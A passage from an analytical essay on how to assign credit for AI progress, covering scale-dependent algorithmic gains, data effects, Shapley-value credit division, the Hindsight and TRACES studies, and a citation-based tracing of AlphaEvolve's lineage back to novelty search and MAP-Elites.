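The other change that matters more at scale corrected mistaken advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of a growing compute budget on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow in proportion. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute at small budgets but a lot at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using published formulas, and it is unclear how many developers had followed the 2020 advice.

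The following gains are extrapolated to about 10²² arithmetic operations, a typical large compute budget in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that do not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
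| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes thus make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap might come from data, errors in the extrapolation or many small ideas that nobody tested.

A gain that grows with compute also makes the phrase "algorithmic progress" misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post that relies heavily on these results, gives an example in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only train larger ones. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the developers have used the same algorithm since 2018.

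Whether there was any progress can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever larger budgets. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

### What this leaves for a small field

If an idea from open-endedness research is typical, it is worth less than a doubling of compute. Compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, so developers could have made up for the lack of rotary encoding in about three months and the lack of SwiGLU in about six weeks. These times are again upper limits.

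But the distribution behind the average is very uneven. A field that had produced only the Transformer could still deserve more credit than all the others in the table. Neither of the two large changes came from open-endedness research, but two cases are weak evidence about where the next one will come from.

Large changes may also be easier to find once compute is plentiful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible implementation would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, so somebody would notice. If so, the people who discovered the Transformer made a smaller counterfactual contribution than its efficiency gain suggests.

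Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method which helps only at scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment. An academic group with little compute could therefore have such a method and never find out. Developers also face the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. The gains that Dai and colleagues measured on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters could therefore grow or vanish in a frontier model.

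### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Applying the results to the compute budgets of 2023 means extending the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and co-led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, calls this extrapolation heroic.

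Small errors in the slopes produce large errors over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tried changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 they set out to explain. Their central estimate also fell from 6,930 in the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference to about half that after revision. They acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

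The exact 88% figure deserves little weight, but the two large changes kept their majority in all of these checks. The main other candidate for a large gain is mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed it gives a constant factor of two, while Forethought cites estimates of 7 and 20 at large scale, with the advantage still growing. If those higher estimates are right, mixture-of-experts would be a third general idea on the list, which would not support the view that progress comes from a great many small ones.

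### Gains that pretraining loss misses

A more serious objection, for open-endedness, is that pretraining loss is the wrong thing for these experiments to measure. It shows how well a model predicts text before the developer has done anything else to it, so it leaves out the effects of post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems, and of building an agent around the model.

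Those stages have mattered a great deal. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes an estimate that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Comparing pretraining losses would miss all of these gains.

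Open-endedness ideas would mostly act in these later stages. Automatic curricula choose training tasks, and AlphaEvolve organizes a search around language models that are already trained. Someone could double the value of AlphaEvolve's program database without changing any Gemini model's pretraining loss. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are therefore weak evidence against the field's influence on agents, and no evidence for it.

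People who favour scale can reasonably reply that the largest of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which is one of Sutton's general methods and may depend on scale just as the Transformer does. A model has to solve a problem some of the time before it can learn from rewards, so a weak model may learn very little this way. Forethought thinks strong dependence on scale is likely but says that nobody has measured it cleanly. If it is right, one general idea and a lot of compute might explain most progress in post-training, as they did in pretraining. For program search, researchers can test this view by checking whether simple baselines do as well as evolutionary methods.

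### Better data as the missing driver

Better training data may explain much of what passes for algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, is vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, though their architectures and training setups are almost identical. Millidge credits the data, which developers now filter heavily, generate with other models and aim at the skills that benchmarks test. They also pay experts large sums to write questions and worked answers. Millidge admitted that the argument rested more on experience than on detailed evidence, and suggested settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data.

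Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different pairings of the two. Losses are hard to compare across different training texts, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7.

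These gains overlap as well. Measured in compute, Patel and Han found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold. They still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

The balance may also be different at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. Patel and Han add that much model research has made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An efficiency score on small models doesn't measure that contribution.

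A real system gives a similar picture. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. This breakdown is guesswork by a blogger who has no experience of training language models and offers it only as a plausibility check.

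Whether open-endedness research deserves credit depends partly on the kind of data. Patel and Han mostly compared ways of selecting from the same web scrape, which does not obviously draw on novelty search. They did not test text or tasks generated by other models, where a method for producing varied and suitably difficult material could help. Even for that kind of data, Millidge gives much of the credit to paid experts and to engineers who build replicas of websites for agents to practise on.

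### How fast software is improving

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses only the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running a model. It controls for competition by using open models, and separately divides out the fall in hardware prices.

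| Source | What becomes cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training a small model to a given score on easy benchmarks | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training to a given loss, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given loss, 2012–2023 | about 2.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running an open model at a given benchmark score | about 3 |
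| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given level of general capability | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | Training, including post-training (Ho's best guess) | about 10 |
| MIRI | Matching a capability that somebody has already reached | about 60 |

Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year. One of the four, which covers only the changes whose value does not depend on scale, is about 9% a year.

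The highest figures are the least relevant to the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the calculation usually leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The lower figures are also questionable, because the method of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Ho now accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

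The choice of rate changes how impressive any single idea looks. An idea that makes training 1.5 times as efficient represents nearly eleven months of progress at Patel and Han's rate, but about nine weeks at Ho's best guess.

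## The view that no field has a definite share

Both views so far assume that credit for a capability gain can be divided into shares, but they disagree about the sizes. A third view is that there are no definite shares when causes depend on one another. On this view, one person could credit a field with 5% of a gain and another could credit it with 50%, even if they agree on every fact.

Imagine a system that searches for better programs. It can use a strong language model or a weak one, and it can keep an archive of varied programs, as AlphaEvolve does, or only its best program. Its scores on some benchmark are:

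| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | 10 | 30 |
| Archive | 12 | 50 |

The archive and the strong model together add 40 points. If the builders add the archive first, it adds 2 points and the model adds 38. If they add the model first, each adds 20. The archive's contribution is therefore 5% or 50% of the gain, depending on the order. Both figures are correct readings of the table, so an enthusiast for open-endedness and a sceptic can each cite one in support.

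### Lewontin's argument about interacting causes

The argument comes from genetics, where people had long asked how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one lays bricks and the other makes the mortar, it makes no sense to divide the credit by comparing volumes of material. Lewontin concludes that once causes interact, it is impossible in principle to say how much of a single event each one produced.

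The exception is when the effects are additive. If the archive were worth 2 points with either model, the full system would score 32, and everyone could agree that the archive contributed 2 and the model 20.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking about differences within a population. They could not say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes, but they could estimate how much of the variation in height was associated with variation in genes. Lewontin objected that the estimate depends on which genes and environments are common in that population.

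The same thing happens with the imaginary system. Suppose many developers build versions of it, and half of the versions have the archive and half, independently, have the strong model. The archive then accounts for 12% of the variance (a measure of spread) in scores, the model for 81%, and their interaction for the rest. If strong models spread to 90% of versions, the archive's share rises to 50% and the model's falls to 46%, although both parts work as before. If every version had the strong model, it would account for none of the variance, even though no version could score above 12 without it. For this reason, comparisons among frontier developers, who all have strong models, are likely to understate the model's importance.

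AlphaEvolve is a single system, so a population-level answer would not settle the credit for it. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves special credit for one individual's trait, even if one explains more of the variation across a population.

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study what he called the real object, a table showing which trait results from each combination of genes and environment. The four scores above form such a table. Anyone who has them can calculate every percentage given so far, but nobody can work back from a percentage to the scores.

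The argument is limited because contributions can sometimes be ranked even when they have no exact shares. In the table, the model contributed at least as much as the archive in either order. Interactions can also shrink a joint gain. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a 7.9-fold gain together instead of the predicted 21.7-fold.

### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

The best-known rule for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Written as a formula, the average over every order of joining is, for contributor i:

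φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the result the group achieves. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the contributors, and the second is what i adds by joining the group.

With two contributors, each order has a chance of one half. The archive gets (2 + 20)/2 = 11 points and the model gets (38 + 20)/2 = 29. Giving each contributor its solo gain, 2 for the archive and 20 for the model, and splitting the remaining 18 points equally produces the same figures.

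Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this rule has in combination. In plain words:

- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Contributors that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A contributor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the result is a sum of two scores, a contributor's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of each.

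The first property is the main attraction. The full system loses 20 points without the archive and 38 without the model, so crediting each field with what would be lost without it assigns 58 points of credit for a 40-point gain. Credit assigned this way can also add up to less than the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Without either man the other would still have invented it, so each made a counterfactual contribution of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

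This doesn't answer Lewontin's objection, however. The 18 extra points appear only when the archive and the model are both present, and the rule splits them equally because there is no reason to favour either. It would likewise give the man who mixed the mortar half the credit for a wall. An equal split may be a fair way to share a prize, but nothing in the system corresponds to the archive's 9 points.

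The result also depends on choices people make before applying the rule, such as the scale. If we measure improvement in ratios, so that going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, the archive's share falls from 27.5% to 21.5%. The choice of scale need not matter much in practice. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, computing power and data. It gave computing power about 30–55% of the credit, and the results held up on a different scale.

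The starting point can matter more. In their Shapley analysis, Ho and colleagues credit algorithms with about 19% of the improvement in OpenAI's GPT-3 over a 2012 model, 11% over a 2016 model and 7% over a 2018 model. These figures are consistent because they cover different periods, so nobody can state the share of GPT-3 owed to algorithms without naming an earlier model.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a contributor. So far, we have credited nobody with the first 10 points. If we add the evaluator and assume that the system scores zero without it, the evaluator gets 27 of the 50 points, the model 16 and the archive only 7. We could also add chips, programming languages and electricity. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) includes a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen in which two people save 50 drowning puppies, and the "correct" share for each is infinitesimal because their parents, grandparents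 and many others were also necessary.

Averaging over every order can seem odd when history followed only one. MAP-Elites existed years before strong language models did, and in that order the archive gets 2 points. But engineers who add an archive to a strong model they already have see a gain of 20. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) discusses a related problem in ranking solvers, programs that compete on a common set of problems. Later solvers are often improved versions of earlier ones, so an old solver adds little to a group that contains its descendants. A "temporal" Shapley value corrects for this by accounting for when each solver appeared. A similar correction would give the early members of a research lineage more credit, but it would make the shares depend on dates as well as performance.

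Calculating the shares also takes many experiments. With ten contributors there are 1,024 combinations to test, and many would be systems nobody has built. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping contributors to reduce the work, but the grouping can change the shares.

### Splitting a field changes its share

Suppose a gain of 12 points would be zero if either of two fields were missing. Splitting the credit equally gives each field 6 points. If one of them is then divided into two fields that are both necessary, each of the three fields gets 4 points, and the divided field's total rises from 6 to 8.

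In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity sends reminders that persuade 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

Quality-diversity algorithms have no obvious boundary of this kind. They could count as their own field or as part of evolutionary computation, the older and broader study of algorithms modelled on natural selection. Suppose LLM-guided evolution brings a gain of 12 points that needs all the fields in each row below:

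| Fields counted | Language modelling | Evolutionary computation, including quality-diversity | Quality-diversity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling; evolutionary computation | 6 | 6 | no separate share |
| Language modelling; quality-diversity; the rest of evolutionary computation | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Network design; training data; quality-diversity; the rest of evolutionary computation | 6 | 6 | 3 |

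The fields did the same work in every row, but language modelling loses 2 points when the neighbouring field is split and regains them when language modelling is split too. AlphaEvolve's program database raises the same difficulty because it draws on both MAP-Elites and island models, which could count as one field's work or two.

Splitting a field doesn't always increase its total credit. Suppose that either of two rival fields could supply all 12 points alone, so each gets 6. If one of them is split into halves that work only in combination, each half gets 2 and the rival gets 8, so the split field's total falls from 6 to 4. Finer boundaries therefore increase a field's credit when its partners can't produce the gain without it, but can reduce that credit when another field could replace it.

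An extension of the rule, which Audoly and colleagues trace to Owen, divides the gain among groups first and then within each group. In the table's second row, evolutionary computation would keep its 6 points as a group, and quality-diversity would get 3 of them. This removes the reward for splitting, but someone still has to choose the groups. University departments and conference names are poor guides because they reflect how researchers organize themselves rather than how their ideas combine.

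### Why a funder might not need shares

Many people who ask about credit are deciding what to fund. They can reply that they need only an estimate of what would change if they added or removed support for one field, not that field's share of the credit for past gains.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the classic defence of this approach. Saving a hundred trapped miners takes four people standing on a platform, and four are already going. If you join them, your equal share is 20 lives, but you could save ten other people by yourself instead. You should save the ten, because the miners will survive without you. In a second case, only three others are going, and you could save fifty people elsewhere instead. Your share of the rescue is only 25 lives, but you should join, because otherwise all hundred miners will die.

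The same reasoning applies to the archive. Suppose a funder who knows that the strong model will exist can pay for either the archive or another project worth 15 points. The archive's Shapley value is 11 points, so it looks worse, but paying for it adds 20 points. Sempere replies that Shapley values handle Parfit's cases correctly if the calculation includes each person's alternatives. This defence is reasonable, but a funder who knows the alternatives well enough to include them can usually compare the outcomes directly.

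Shares and marginal effects also differ in real software. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) examined a collection of algorithms for a combined routing and packing problem. The algorithm with the lowest Shapley value also performed worst alone, but it added the most to the rest of the collection. Anyone who used Shapley values to choose which algorithm to drop would have dropped the one whose loss would reduce the collection's performance most.

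The marginal approach is enough when a funder controls one decision, can estimate its effect, and can take everyone else's decisions as given. It can fail when several funders use it at once. If two fields could each have supplied the same archive, cutting funding for just one of them wouldn't prevent it from appearing. But if each field's funder reasons this way, both may cut, and the archive never appears. Parfit makes the same point about two people who shoot a victim simultaneously, where either shot would have killed. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so we have to consider what the two do together.

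Funders who take each other's decisions as given can also miss a joint gain. Suppose the archive costs the equivalent of 5 points and the strong model costs 25. If neither exists yet, the archive alone would bring 2 points and the model alone 20, so two funders who each assume the other won't contribute will both decline, even though together they would have spent 30 and gained 40. This approach can also invite manipulation. Sempere warns that a donor who always completes projects others have started gives them a reason to commit early to their own favourites and leave that donor to pay the rest.

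Thresholds are a problem even for a single funder. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who needs two people to lift a heavy lump of rock. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who judged the second by the first would never hire the second. They argue that charity evaluators make this mistake when they use past returns to predict the return on the next donation. Shapley values would help in principle, but calculating them requires knowing what groups of every size would achieve, and often nobody knows where the threshold lies. Research funders often face the same uncertainty. If a small field has produced nothing useful so far, they can't tell from its record alone whether more money would be wasted or would pay for the one result that makes the earlier work usable.

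## Whether the ideas reached frontier systems: evidence from citations

We can study a field's influence on a system without first agreeing on how to divide credit. The usual evidence is citations in research papers. For AlphaEvolve, citations give clear evidence of one link and weak evidence of others. Investigators also have to choose how far back to look and what to count, and two American studies from the 1960s reached opposite conclusions partly because they chose differently.

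### Counting and classifying citations

The simplest method is to count how many later papers cite a work. Counts are easy to collect and give a rough idea of which papers a field pays attention to, but a paper that builds on an algorithm counts the same as one that mentions it in a list of ten related methods. Fields also differ in size and citation habits, so a hundred citations in a small field may reflect more influence than a thousand in a large one.

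A better method is to read the passage around each citation and classify why the authors cited the work. Common schemes have about six categories: background, motivation, use of a method, extension, comparison, and ideas for future work. The AlphaEvolve white paper shows how much this can change the picture. In their introduction, their description of the system and their discussion of evolutionary methods, Novikov and colleagues cite FunSearch seven times, the 2022 paper *Evolution through Large Models* twice and MAP-Elites once. A count of mentions would put MAP-Elites last, but the reasons for the citations suggest a different order:

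| Earlier work | How Novikov and colleagues describe it | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Their previous system, which AlphaEvolve substantially enhances | Extension and comparison |
| MAP-Elites | One of two inspirations for the database's algorithm | Use |
| Island models | The other inspiration | Use |
| Genetic programming | A long tradition that AlphaEvolve extends | Extension or background |
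| *Evolution through Large Models* | A related approach that evolved programs for simulated robots | Comparison or background |

The last two rows have two possible categories because the wording allows both. "Extends a long tradition" could mean that the team studied genetic programming and built on it, or it could be a polite way to begin a survey of earlier work.

### Following an idea through several papers

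Classifying citations one at a time doesn't show how an idea travelled through a whole literature. *Main path analysis*, which Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced in 1989, looks for the most important route. Each citation is an arrow from the older paper to the newer one, and an arrow's weight is the number of routes from the oldest paper to the newest that pass through it. In one common version, the main path is the route with the highest total weight.

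Suppose there are five papers, A to E, from oldest to newest. B and C both cite A, D cites B and C, and E cites C and D. Three routes of citation links lead from A to E: A-B-D-E, A-C-D-E and A-C-E. Two routes use the link between A and C, two use the link between D and E, and each of the other links belongs to only one route.

| Route | Weights of its arrows | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → D → E | 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 |
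| A → B → D → E | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
| A → C → E | 2 + 1 | 3 |

The main path therefore runs through C. But suppose that D made no use of C and cited it only because a reviewer asked for the citation. Without that citation, two routes remain and every arrow has a weight of 1. The route through B and D scores 3 and the route through C scores 2, so the main path runs through B instead of C. One citation matters less in a network of thousands of papers, but a widespread habit of citing certain well-known works could have the same effect. This version of the method also favours long routes, because every extra arrow adds to the total.

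Text-based methods can find borrowing that nobody cited. A researcher might take a distinctive phrase such as "quality-diversity", find its first appearance, and see which groups started using it and when. More elaborate methods represent each document's content as a list of numbers and use these lists to calculate how similar two documents are. A paper may have been influential if it resembles later work much more than earlier work, for example if its average similarity is 0.6 to later papers and 0.2 to earlier ones, a ratio of 3.

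But papers can resemble each other without one descending from the other. *Ideas Have Genomes* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) gives examples from computer vision. Faster R-CNN and DETR both find objects in images, but DETR replaced the older system's central mechanism. The vision transformer, by contrast, took its mechanism from the original Transformer but applied it to images instead of text. Comparing papers by topic could easily make the first pair look more closely related than the second.

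### Two studies of the same question with opposite answers

In the 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo aircraft. For each one, teams of scientists and engineers looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used. They traced these advances back to "events", each a new idea and the work of testing it.

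The teams identified 710 events, all since the Second World War. Of these, 61% came from work aimed at the needs of a specific system. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. In a 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, classed 9% of the events as science and only 0.3%, or about two events, as undirected science, meaning research meant to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

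This result was uncomfortable for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funded undirected research, so it commissioned a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations back to their scientific origins: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). About 70% of the events it identified were "nonmission" research, the study's term for undirected work. It concluded that such research had provided the origins of all five innovations.

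| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What the teams traced | 20 military systems, compared with their predecessors | Five new civilian technologies |
| How far back they looked | To 1945, or about 20 years | To the 1850s in some cases |
| Undirected research as a share of events | 0.3% | About 70% |

Part of the difference comes from how far back the studies looked. In Hindsight's data, directed basic research appeared to take about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A search that stopped at 1945 was therefore likely to miss much of the undirected work. TRACES found that 70% of nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of mission-oriented ones.

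These figures make it possible to estimate what TRACES would have found with Hindsight's 20-year limit. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission research, and the limit would have left 21 of them. The other 30 were mission-oriented research or later development work. If development work was at least as recent as mission-oriented research, between 19 and 30 of these would have remained. Nonmission research would then have made up roughly 41–53% of the remaining events. That is much lower than 70% but still far above 0.3%, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than the time limit.

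Hindsight and TRACES probably reached different results partly because they studied different subjects. An improved missile mostly needs better versions of known parts, whereas the first electron microscope needed new physics. The studies also defined undirected research differently. TRACES counted research as undirected if its motive was knowledge without special regard for use. Hindsight did so only if the research did not clearly belong to a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission. Research on crystals done out of curiosity, but as part of a military programme, could therefore count as undirected in TRACES and directed in Hindsight.

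Counting events also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major discovery. The Hindsight teams found that many of the systems relied on transistor technology, but each event in its development still counted as one.

Each sponsor got a study that supported the research it paid for. Isenson calculated that the Defense Department had supported, directly or indirectly, 95% of the science and technology used in its systems, although industry and other agencies accounted for nearly 40% of the relevant spending. The department took this as a reason to keep funding its own research, but Isenson warned against using the findings to judge the value of scientific knowledge as a whole.

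Tracing AlphaEvolve's ancestry requires similar choices. A search going back five years from 2025 finds FunSearch and *Evolution through Large Models*, both from large AI developers. Going back ten years adds MAP-Elites, and fifteen adds Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper on novelty search. Going back to the early 1990s also adds a large literature on genetic programming, so the share of events from open-endedness research would probably fall again. Hindsight's rule of counting only what the predecessor lacked would exclude island models, which FunSearch already used, but keep MAP-Elites.

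### From novelty search to AlphaEvolve

The first step, from novelty search to MAP-Elites, is well documented. Soon after inventing novelty search, Lehman and Stanley added local competition to it. Mouret and Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015, which has a similar aim but uses a simpler method, a fixed grid of cells. They tested it against other algorithms, including Lehman and Stanley's combined method, so they clearly knew the earlier work and were trying to improve on it.

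*Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Lehman, Stanley and four colleagues at OpenAI, is connected even more directly to the earlier work. Lehman and Stanley invented novelty search, and the paper's method uses MAP-Elites. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by changing them at random, but most random changes break the program. Lehman and colleagues had a language model propose the changes instead, because a model trained on code has learned what sensible edits look like.

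Evolution through Large Models used a language model to modify programs that build simulated walking robots, and MAP-Elites to sort the robots by height, width and mass. Starting from a few hand-written programs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones, which the team then used to train a model that designs robots to suit a given terrain. The combination of a language model and MAP-Elites already had most of the parts of AlphaEvolve's loop.

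The next step, to FunSearch in 2023, is the weakest. The FunSearch team at Google DeepMind cited *Evolution through Large Models* as earlier work on LLM-guided evolution, but stored its programs differently, using an island model. Within each island, FunSearch groups programs by their scores on the individual test inputs. At regular intervals it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. This design preserves variety, as MAP-Elites does, but it comes from a different branch of evolutionary computation.

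The citation shows that the FunSearch team knew about the 2022 paper by the time they published, but not whether they got the idea of the loop from it. Several groups were combining language models with evolutionary search around that time, and the team may have found the paper after FunSearch was already working.

The link between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve is not in doubt. Six of AlphaEvolve's 18 authors also worked on FunSearch, and Novikov and colleagues call FunSearch their previous agent. MAP-Elites, however, didn't reach AlphaEvolve through FunSearch, and the white paper cites it separately. The five papers therefore contain two lines of influence. One runs from novelty search through MAP-Elites directly to AlphaEvolve's database, and the other runs from FunSearch to the system as a whole. *Evolution through Large Models* may connect the two or may be a parallel invention.

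### What the AlphaEvolve paper credits

The AlphaEvolve paper credits MAP-Elites and island models in a single sentence, which doesn't explain what the system took from each. The surrounding description doesn't specify which features separate one kind of program from another, or whether the database has a grid of cells. "Inspired by" could mean that the team adapted MAP-Elites closely or borrowed only the general aim of keeping good programs of different kinds.

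In the white paper's related-work section, Novikov and colleagues give broader credit to genetic programming, which had earlier succeeded in areas such as scheduling and finding formulas that fit data. They argue that the older methods are limited by handwritten rules for changing programs, which are hard to design and may miss important features of a subject. AlphaEvolve uses language models instead. Lehman and colleagues had made much the same case three years earlier. Novikov and colleagues cite that work among several related efforts and distinguish AlphaEvolve from them by its scale, flexibility and generality. Neither the description of the database nor the discussion of evolutionary methods mentions novelty search or open-endedness by name.

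The documents therefore support the narrow claim that a quality-diversity algorithm, which clearly descends from novelty search, influenced how AlphaEvolve stores its programs. Novikov and colleagues mostly credit FunSearch and genetic programming for the rest of the evolutionary design. Crediting open-endedness research with the whole loop requires arguing that FunSearch got the loop from *Evolution through Large Models*, and citations alone can't establish that.

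### Influence that leaves no citation

The absence of a citation is weak evidence against influence, because many ideas spread without one. Project Hindsight, a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, found that the transfer of knowledge from scientists to engineers relied heavily on personal contact. Its teams could find this out because they interviewed hundreds of people and searched old files, rather than relying only on published papers. When a researcher joins a company and suggests a method in a meeting, the only public trace may be a name in the acknowledgements. Failed experiments can also influence a design by showing what to avoid, and companies rarely publish them.

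Ideas also spread through education. About nine in ten of the people the Hindsight teams connected with an event had a degree in science or engineering. Isenson thought a major benefit of undirected research was what engineers had learned from it as undergraduates, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. A missile engineer uses Newton's laws every day without citing Newton, and people generally become less likely to name an idea's source as their profession absorbs the idea more completely.

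Ideas also change names as they move between fields. A software engineer might use "database of earlier attempts" for what a quality-diversity researcher calls an "archive of stepping stones." According to the AlphaEvolve paper, the main purpose of the program database is to bring back previously explored ideas in later generations. This aim and the team's guess about why scoring programs on several measures helps both resemble arguments from the quality-diversity literature, but neither passage includes a citation. It is unclear from the text whether the team absorbed these arguments from that literature or worked them out from its own results.

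### Citations without influence

Other citations suggest more influence than there was. Authors cite papers to please a likely reviewer, to show that they know the literature, or because everyone else cites them. They also cite their own earlier work, which can raise a small group's count even if no outsider has used its ideas. Many researchers write the related-work section last, so it may list papers they found only after finishing their system.

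A citation's position helps separate these cases. A citation attached to a particular component in the description of a method is better evidence than one in a list of related papers. By this standard, the AlphaEvolve paper's citation of MAP-Elites is strong evidence. Novikov and colleagues could easily have described their database without mentioning MAP-Elites, and they had little to gain from naming an algorithm from outside the company.

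Dated design documents, early versions of the code and interviews with the engineers would be even better evidence. They could show whether the team had MAP-Elites in mind when it designed the database or noticed the similarity later. Google DeepMind's internal records would probably settle the question.

### Using AI to reconstruct the history of ideas

Experts need a lot of time to read thousands of papers closely enough to tell inherited ideas from similar ones, so AI systems that could do this would be useful. Zhou and colleagues built IG-Bench to test this ability. They break each paper into small parts, such as the problem it addresses, the mechanism it uses and the limitation it tries to fix. They then compare an earlier paper with a later one and record which parts the later one inherited, changed, dropped, imported from elsewhere or invented. Two papers that share only a problem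 don't count as parent and child.

Language models did the first pass, and experts checked it. The result covers 1,961 lineages of three to seven papers each, across ten scientific domains. The exam has 1,029 questions of 42 kinds. The system's tasks include putting papers in order of descent, spotting a paper that doesn't belong, and identifying the mechanism that passed from one paper to the next.

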